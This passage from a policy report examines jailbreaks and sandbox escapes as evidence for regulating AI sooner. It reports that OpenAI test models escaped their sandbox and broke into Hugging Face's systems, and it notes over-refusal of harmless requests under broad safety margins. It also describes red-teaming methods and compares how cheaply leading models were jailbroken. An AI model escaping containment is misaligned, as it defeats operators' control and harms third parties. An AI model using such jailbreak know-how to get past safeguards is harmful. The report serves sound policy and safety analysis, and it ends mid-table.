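# Jailbreaks and sandbox escapes as evidence of how fast dangerous AI capabilities spread, and the case for governing sooner

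## What jailbreaks, sandboxes and safeguards are

A jailbreak is a way of wording or structuring requests that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. A safeguard is anything a provider uses to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse or checking who holds an account. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps a model or program away from other systems and the internet, and a sandbox escape occurs when a model reaches systems outside it. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic after learning of a jailbreak, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

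### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. Many of its abilities, including some dangerous ones, come from this stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, gives the example that a model trained on virology papers may be better at assisting harmful work in biology. Developers can filter out such text before training. This works against some unwanted abilities, but it is expensive at the scale of modern training data, filters make mistakes, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on context.

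Models learn to refuse later, when developers train them further on example answers and human ratings. The main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that raters mark as good. If raters prefer a refusal when someone asks for help building a bomb, the model becomes likely to refuse that request and similar ones.

Training gives a model a tendency to refuse some requests, but the ability to answer them usually remains, and a jailbreak can unlock it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), traces this weakness to how machine learning works. A model learns the line between requests to answer and requests to refuse from a finite set of examples, so it learns only an approximation. Better examples make the approximation more accurate, but no model applies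 the line perfectly to every wording it might meet.

Developers try to close the gaps by collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them. They need an example of each failure before they can train against it, so attackers tend to stay ahead. One public effort that Bengio and colleagues cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

### Layers around the model

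Trained refusal sometimes fails, so providers add other checks. One of the most important is the classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If they flagged a prompt, the user got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

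A classifier can block a harmless request or let a harmful one through, and a developer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. The classifier must also withstand people who are trying to fool it, which takes further research and testing, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This affected ordinary users. The day after the release, a journalist was switched to the weaker model when he asked "What is protein?", as he reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

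Hacking is especially hard for classifiers to handle because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts security requests into four bands: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk uses, such as breaking into a system to test it; low-risk uses, which mostly serve defence; and benign uses, such as debugging. A hired tester and a criminal may type the same high-risk request, and the text alone may not show who is asking or with whose permission.

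So providers look at the account as well as the message. They keep records and later search them for patterns of misuse. Anthropic, for example, required everyone who used Fable 5 to let it store prompts and outputs for 30 days. Monitoring lets a provider cut off malicious users, though Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to detect and that enforcement sometimes hinders useful safety research. Providers can also restrict what a model will do for accounts they find suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk.

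Identity checks work in the opposite direction, by loosening the limits for people the provider has decided to trust. The pressure for this came partly from defenders. Many of them had been running into frequent refusals across frontier models, the most capable models of the day, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers:

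| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | None |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

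Individual applicants need a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Some activities, such as extortion, are prohibited in every tier. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on several models for verified defensive work. Users who want fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra need the upper tier, Daybreak Red, and only organisations can apply for it.

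Engineers call this layering of imperfect barriers "defence in depth". Someone who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past the classifiers, and someone who manages both may lose their account later. The protection depends on the provider running the model on its own computers, which is not always the case.

### What a jailbreak gives its user

Jailbreaks range from trivial to grave. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and nonuniversal if it works for only one or a few. One universal jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days got answers on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content. Some jailbreaks are trivial because they get past a classifier only within its safety margin, where the help they unlock was probably harmless anyway.

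Anthropic's draft scale rates the danger of hacking-related jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It first considers uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model's help than with the other tools available to them. If uplift is zero, the scoring stops, however broad or easy the jailbreak may be. Otherwise, the scale also considers the jailbreak's reach, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

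Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. The rating would be zero if a jailbroken model did the same thing today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. CNAS agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle, but adds that good defences can make successful attacks rare and difficult. If both are right, the mere fact that someone has jailbroken a model is not very informative. A jailbreak's significance depends on how much work it took, how much it unlocked, and whether the same help was already available elsewhere.

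### Capable models without their safeguards

If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can also fix a jailbreak by training a new classifier, and the fix then applies to every user at once.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can undo the training that taught the model to refuse, or delete the filters that came with it, and no provider monitors their use. The developer also cannot recall the model once it is released. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined users can still find copies elsewhere.

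Open weights let researchers study a model closely, let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let poorer institutions adapt systems they could not afford to build. Developers also have some ways to make tampering harder. According to the same survey, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. It is still uncertain whether such measures work against real attackers.

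Developers sometimes remove safeguards themselves. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A public product can therefore contain hacking skill that its developer considers too dangerous for general use, with safeguards to keep customers from using it. The higher tiers of the verification schemes also relax safeguards for trusted users. Developers also lower safeguards in their own laboratories, where the user is a test program and the model usually works as an agent.

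### Agents and the environments that hold them

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. While a chat model answers questions about a program, an agent can open the program, run it, edit it and try again. Its mistakes and misbehaviour can therefore directly affect other computers, so developers confine it.

The sandboxes described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A sandbox carries out the actions a model requests, such as editing a presentation, and restricts what code the model can run and whether the effects can reach the outside world. For some tasks OpenAI also disables internet access. A completely isolated agent can do little useful work, so operators tend to leave narrow openings, each of which is a possible escape route. OpenAI, for example,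 let its models install software packages through a service on its internal network.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, warns that agents could also find and exploit weaknesses in the sandboxes that testers use. To measure whether they can, the institute built a test that places one sandbox inside another, so an agent that escapes the inner one is still cut off from real systems.

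Developers test models' hacking skill because their safety policies tie the strength of safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. A company that underestimated such a model's abilities would release it with safeguards too weak for the risk.

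Testers turn safeguards down because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done a hacking task, and someone with a jailbreak might later get it to try. OpenAI estimates the upper limit of a model's skill by running it without the classifiers that guard its public products. The reasoning is sound, but the arrangement is uncomfortable because testers tell a model with reduced safeguards to attack software, and rely heavily on a sandbox to keep it away from everyone else's computers.

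### Two different failures

In a jailbreak, a person defeats limits on what the model will do for them. A sandbox escape happens when the model gets outside limits that its operator set, which can happen without a malicious person being involved. OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction in its plans for Astra, where it treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as separate routes to serious harm. It notes that the model's own actions could cause such harm while it is still in development.

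Jailbreaks and sandbox escapes are evidence of different things. A jailbreak affects who can use a model's capabilities but does not add to them, and it gives people little new ability if the model is weak or other tools offer the same help. A sandbox escape is evidence of what a model can do and how well its operator has contained it. It may show that the model can break into a real, defended system, but it does not give the public that ability, especially if the model is unreleased and running with reduced safeguards. An escape does not always require much skill either, because somebody may have left the barrier open.

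The word "sandbox" can also be misleading here. In one of OpenAI's assessments, Astra built an attack that broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox. That sandbox was part of the target, and Astra's task was to break it, so the result is evidence of hacking skill, not of a model escaping its operator's limits.

A jailbreak matters more if the model can break into defended systems, and an escape during a test matters more if people will soon be able to download an equally skilled model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach that level of skill soon.

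This report examines the claim that jailbreaks and sandbox escapes together show dangerous AI capabilities reaching more people sooner than expected. If so, the argument goes, governments have less time than they thought to regulate AI.

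## The argument from easier misuse to faster governance

The argument for regulating AI sooner has six premises:

1. Frontier models can help people cause serious harm.
2. Safeguards are the main thing that keeps most people from getting this help.
3. People find ways past the safeguards quickly, and others soon copy them.
4. Someone who gets past the safeguards gains real uplift.
5. Defenders cannot adapt before many people can get this help.
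6. Rules can change the outcome.

If all of these premises are true, governments have good reason to act sooner than they had planned. But the argument can fail at any of them. If a jailbroken model is no more useful to a criminal than a search engine, it hardly matters how many people can jailbreak it. If hospitals and power companies can secure their systems within weeks, an attacker who gets a capable model after six months is too late. Jailbreaks and sandbox escapes are evidence about only some of the premises. They don't show how fast defenders can work or whether a law would help.

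### Who makes the argument

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) defend much of this argument in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both work for AI safety organisations, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. They argue that safeguards are not robust, since researchers consistently find ways around them, and that the stakes rise with every release because each new model can do more. They also cite reports that terrorists and criminals already use jailbreaks.

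Their demands are fairly modest. They want developers to accept jailbreak reports year-round, publish the standards they use to grade them, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. Later, an independent clearinghouse would pass each report to every affected developer at once and publish how long fixes take. Regulators could base mandatory deadlines on this system. The proposal comes partly from experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, and got only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, but it helps explain why some researchers don't want to depend on companies' goodwill.

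*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies similar reasoning to open-weight models. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. It proposes that developers release the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. This reasoning relies on the fact that a government that delays a release can allow it later, while nobody can take back weights that people have already copied.

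Rules can also be hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Several AI companies faced a similar choice in 2025. They could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards without waiting for proof.

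In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she disagrees that the only answer is to keep most people from having capable models indefinitely. She attributes that view to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments and companies to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and build safeguards into models.

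### Estimating the number of extra attacks

A simple formula shows how some of the premises fit together:

Extra successful attacks = N × t × b × s

N is the number of people who would like to carry out an attack, t is the share of them who try, b is the chance that someone who tries gets past the safeguards, and s is how much the model's help adds to that person's chance of success.

Suppose 1,000 people try. Then someone publishes a jailbreak, and b rises from 0.1 to 0.8, so 800 people get the model's help instead of 100. The number of extra attacks depends heavily on s:

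| Added chance of success (s) | Extra attacks when b is 0.1 | Extra attacks when b is 0.8 | Increase due to the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The jailbreak is equally effective in both cases, but it causes 40 times as many attacks when the model's help adds 2 percentage points as when it adds 0.05.

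Evidence about jailbreaks bears only on b. If a tester gets past a model's safeguards in an afternoon, b may be high, but the tester has learned nothing about how many people want to attack a water system or how often the model's help would decide whether they succeed.

The formula assumes that everyone makes one attempt, that they are all equally skilled, and that the model either helps fully or not at all. It also treats the four numbers as independent, but an easy jailbreak might lead more people to try, which would raise t. People skilled enough to find their own jailbreak may also need the model least, in which case multiplying the averages overstates the danger. The formula also doesn't account for how much damage each attack does, so the result is the same 0.35 expected extra attacks whether they are website outages or pandemics.

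*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more realistic version that measures effort instead of a single probability of getting past the safeguards. The paper, written partly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a hypothetical developer could show that its safeguards keep risk low. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester succeeds with over time. It then adds time for obstacles that it tests separately, such as having to open a new account after a ban.

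The developer also estimates how a novice's chance of causing harm grows with the time they put in, both with and without the model. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Safeguards take up some of the novice's time, so the developer also estimates how long novices will keep trying before they give up. The risk from the model is the expected harm if the developer releases it, minus the expected harm if it does not.

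Copying matters so much to the argument because it spares people the effort of finding a jailbreak themselves. Suppose a model without safeguards would save a novice ten weeks of work. A jailbreak that took twelve weeks to find would save the novice no time, but if someone else found it and posted it online, the novice would save nearly the full ten weeks. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer therefore keeps testing after release, watches for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and forecasts the risk a month ahead to allow time to respond. The month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real company would need.

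*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how AI changes the damage from hacking. It divides nine kinds of attack into steps and estimates the annual damage if attackers used little or no AI. It then estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts produced estimates on a larger scale.

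AI available at the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. This suggests that AI affects how many people attack and how often, not only how well they do it. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

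Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of such numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI risk has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model. Murray and colleagues think rough numbers are still worth publishing because experts can use them to find exactly where they disagree. Nobody can fill in the simple formula with confidence, but it is modestly useful in the same way because it shows that a jailbreak demonstration doesn't provide most of the values needed.

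### Help compared with what?

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines "marginal risk" as the extra risk a model creates beyond existing technologies or another baseline. The paper is about open-weight models, but the same question applies to jailbroken models.

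"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses marginal risk by identifying who the attackers are and what they would do, how much risk already exists, what defences are in place, what evidence there is that the model makes things worse, and how easily society could defend against the added risk. It also requires the assumptions to be stated. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they did not by themselves establish that open models had increased the risk.

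Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that find security flaws. Such tools had existed for years, defenders used them too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open models had made these images much easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and the available defences looked weak.

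The February 2024 judgement about security flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Models have since improved greatly, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra indicates, so that judgement is a poor guide to current models.

The choice of comparison can also decide the answer. A jailbroken frontier model may give an attacker much more help than a web search, but almost no more than an equally capable open-weight model that anyone can download. Comparing each model only with the previous one can make every release look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

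### Why dangerous capabilities spread

Safeguards would matter less if only a few companies could ever build a dangerous model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the ability to build such a model tends to spread. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing power needed for this task about every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

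Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance, p, as a function of the money someone invests in computing power, i:

p = f(i)

The function improves over time, so the same investment buys better performance each year. For example, f₂₀₂₇(i) > f₂₀₂₆(i).

Any fixed level of performance therefore becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A company that keeps spending the same amount also gets better and better models, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first. Smaller companies reach it later, and eventually individuals do too, although by then the leaders have usually moved further ahead. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people.

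In this basic model, nobody changes how much they spend, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending quickly and kept many of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, other people no longer have to pay for the training, and the capability spreads at once. People can also avoid the training cost by stealing a model.

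Falling costs make some rules much harder to enforce than others. Toner points out that a rule for the most advanced models affects only a few companies, because training at the frontier stays expensive. A rule about a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, has to cover more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon requires less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land. Rules against misuse are of this harder kind, because a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

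### How long defenders have

If the capability is going to spread anyway, safeguards can still give people time to prepare. Toner calls this time the "adaptation buffer": a limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can protect themselves. The part of it that safeguards provide is the restricted window, which starts when the capability first appears. It ends when unskilled people can use a bypass, or when an open-weight model matches the capability, whichever comes first:

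Restricted window = min(time until an easy bypass, time until an equal open-weight model)

Suppose open models are 6.5 months behind closed ones and defenders need nine months to prepare. Even if a closed model's safeguards hold for a year, attackers can use an open model with the same capability after 6.5 months, leaving defenders exposed for 2.5 months. If someone publishes an easy jailbreak after two months, defenders are exposed for seven. Making the safeguards last two years instead of one wouldn't help, because the open model would still arrive after 6.5 months.

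This too is only an illustration. A provider can reopen the window by fixing a jailbreak, but not once an open model has been released. Skilled attackers may get the capability earlier than everyone else, and some people may lack the computing power to run a large open model. Defenders also finish at different times. A bank may have secured its systems while a small hospital is still looking for someone to do the work.

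The calculation also assumes that defenders start work as soon as the capability appears, which can happen only if the developer notices it and tells them. They could start earlier with a good forecast. Toner recommends forecasting as one way to lengthen the buffer, alongside limited efforts to delay the capability's spread. In the example, three months' warning would let defenders finish six months after the capability appeared, just before the open model arrived.

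*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes what defenders could do with the time. It traces harm through a chain of events: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and limits on release act on development and spread. Adaptation reduces harm later in the chain, whatever capabilities exist and however widely they have spread.

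One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving away access to a company's systems. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise the emails, limit who can open sensitive files, and plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful. Fewer people will try an attack if it is harder to prepare or more likely to be punished. Better security lowers their chance of success, and backups and repair plans limit the damage.

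Adaptation can take a long time. Bernardi and colleagues note that decades passed between widespread understanding of the dangers of smoking and measures to reduce it. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. Someone might discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. There would then be no restricted window for the new capability, and defenders would have to rely on the preparations they had already made.

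### Restricting access or building defences

The main objection to the argument also starts from the fact that capabilities spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments therefore cannot keep powerful AI restricted for long and should instead invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

They doubt that model safeguards can ever be the main defence, because a request alone often doesn't show whether its purpose is harmful. Filters, browsers and operating systems, for example, offer better protection against fraudulent emails, and they work whichever model or person wrote the message.

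Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions on access would be hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, criminals can ignore licensing rules, and monitoring has to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper. Relying on restrictions also creates a single point of failure. If someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, a society that has neglected its other defences is suddenly vulnerable. Restrictions may also leave most products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw affects all of them. Computer worms exploited a similar dependence on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

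Others have reached similar conclusions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) argues that export controls cannot keep up with a technology so cheap to copy, and calls for AI systems that detect and contain attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* predicts that the work will look more like fraud prevention than traditional arms control.

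In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They argue that to hold capabilities back for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and decide which new models companies may release. They worry that it would then claim similar powers over each new technology. As a warning, they cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

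The reply to this objection is that even a temporary restriction gives people time to build defences. Many people on both sides accept some version of this. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give society more time. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a while before equally capable open models appear. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that government-backed testing before release could help defenders prepare if done well, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

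The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it. In the earlier example, delaying the open model by 2.5 months would close the gap. If defenders needed three years, the same delay would make little difference. If nobody used the time to prepare, the delay would only postpone the attacks. Restrictions also do harm from the day they begin, because they keep useful tools from researchers, businesses and defenders.

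The case for restriction is stronger where defence is unusually difficult. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biology may be such an area, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker one. They advise governments to prepare ways to limit the spread of such capabilities before they appear. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can screen orders whether or not the customer used AI.

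The case for resilience also has an internal tension. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because organisations take time to adopt new tools and change how they work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this for advanced AI. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption is a problem for defence. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to change, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are often poorly protected. Better defences are likely to reach these places late, and a few more months might be useful to them but not enough.

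Building defences also requires government action. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They also want governments to fund security for institutions that cannot afford it, though they admit the US government has been poor at this kind of work. Toner, who opposes indefinite restriction, thinks preparing for even one of these threats will take several large projects that need to start urgently.

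## Tests of how hard safeguards are to break

The premise that people find ways past safeguards quickly is easier to test than the other five. Testers try to get forbidden help from a model and record how long they needed, how many attempts they made or how much they spent. Governments, AI companies and researchers have published several such results since late 2025. Testers got past some models' safeguards within minutes, while one company's defences held for more than a thousand hours.

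### The UK government's figures

A team at the UK's AI Security Institute has been attacking AI safeguards since about 2023, in cooperation with most leading developers. Davies (2025), a member of the team, summarized its findings in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The team looks for universal jailbreaks that reliably extract accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a real project would need, rather than a single toxic answer.

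The team had broken every model it tried, but some took much longer than others. Breaking one model took about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Davies admits that hours of work are a crude measure. He also compared only two models, so the typical model may have improved much less.

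A model can be well defended against one kind of misuse and poorly against another. The team needed about five hours to get help with biological weapons from one model, and about 10 minutes to get other harmful content from it. Davies attributes the difference to companies' spending on defenses against the few kinds of misuse that worry them most. This helps explain why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while people post offensive output from the same model on social media.

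The newest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. According to the summary published with the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The safeguards on open-weight models had also improved much less.

More capable models were only slightly better on average at resisting attacks in a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company. The institute compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R-squared was 0.097, which means that differences in test scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies concludes that the large improvements came from deliberate investment, for example in classifiers and special training. If he is right, companies can make safeguards stronger by investing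 in them, but more capable models alone won't bring much improvement.

The institute's testers have advantages that most attackers lack. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on what to block. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off some protections so that they could attack others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to get the same result. But seven hours is one working day, and a determined group could keep trying for months.

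### January to June 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic's defences produced the best result for any developer in this series. CNAS reports that red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. That is about one attempt every 31 seconds, so the total probably includes many quick variations on the same idea.

The advantage didn't last. In February, the UK institute developed a stronger automated way to find jailbreaks in closed models, which CNAS credits with starting a period of easier discovery. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The technology news site The Decoder reported that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including requests that had the model work as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times,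 but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that expert red-teamers found the jailbreak, so the six-hour figure applies to specialists.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. The institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange, and days to extend it to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS takes these figures from Anthropic's documentation for the model. Researchers at Amazon also reported a jailbreak within days of the release, which led to the US export controls.

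It is hard to tell why Anthropic's defences held for 1,700 hours in January but for only hours on its new model in June. By June the institute had a better method, and its testers may have been more skilled or had better access than the red-teamers in January. Fable 5 also needed protection against misuse of its hacking abilities, which is particularly hard for classifiers to provide. Any of these could explain much of the difference.

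### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Results from different testers are a poor guide to which company's safeguards are better. FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks against four models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

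Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a field and kept it if it worked on at least half. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests under the same rule. Finally, they ran those that passed on all 72 requests in the field, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of them. A combination could qualify by doing this in only one field, so their use of "universal" is looser than CNAS's.

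| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Experience made a great difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored their combinations to any particular model, so an attacker who focused on one could probably do better. Finding a Grok 4.5 jailbreak for hacking alone cost about $24, according to FAR.AI's plain-language summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

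Newer models from the same company weren't always safer. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Despite the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both models can be jailbroken. The UK institute had already jailbroken Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI also found nothing when it tested GPT-5.5, which the institute had broken in six hours. OpenAI had updated that model's safeguards in the meantime, which may be part of the reason. But Timm and colleagues also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are powerful but tend to be more complex and expensive.

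Even if a thousand random attempts all fail, the true success rate could also be as high as about 0.3% by chance, at the usual 95% confidence level. With more than 100 million possible combinations, hundreds of thousands could work without any appearing in the sample.

Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard. A model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protections that competitors already use. The strongest safeguards they tested had taken more than a year to develop. Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI its layered defences that July. This fits Davies's view that investment explains most of the improvement.

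The counts are uncertain because an AI system judged whether each answer was harmful enough to count as a success. When people checked a sample, they found that the system had missed 11% of the real successes in hacking and 33% in biology. If it missed a third at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since 10 combinations did qualify against Grok 4.3, but the zeros in biology are still weaker evidence of safety than they look. Automated judges can also report successes that aren't real. Franco (2026) ran hundreds of thousands of attempts against two Anthropic models and guarded against this by counting only the successes that a majority of three judges confirmed.

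The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone carry out an attack.

Even so, a hundredfold difference in cost matters for the formula for extra attacks. If one model refuses, an attacker can try another, so b, the chance of getting past the safeguards, depends heavily on the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack. Strong safeguards on Claude do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok.

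### OpenAI's tests of Astra

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports how often three generations of its models refused harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks:

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
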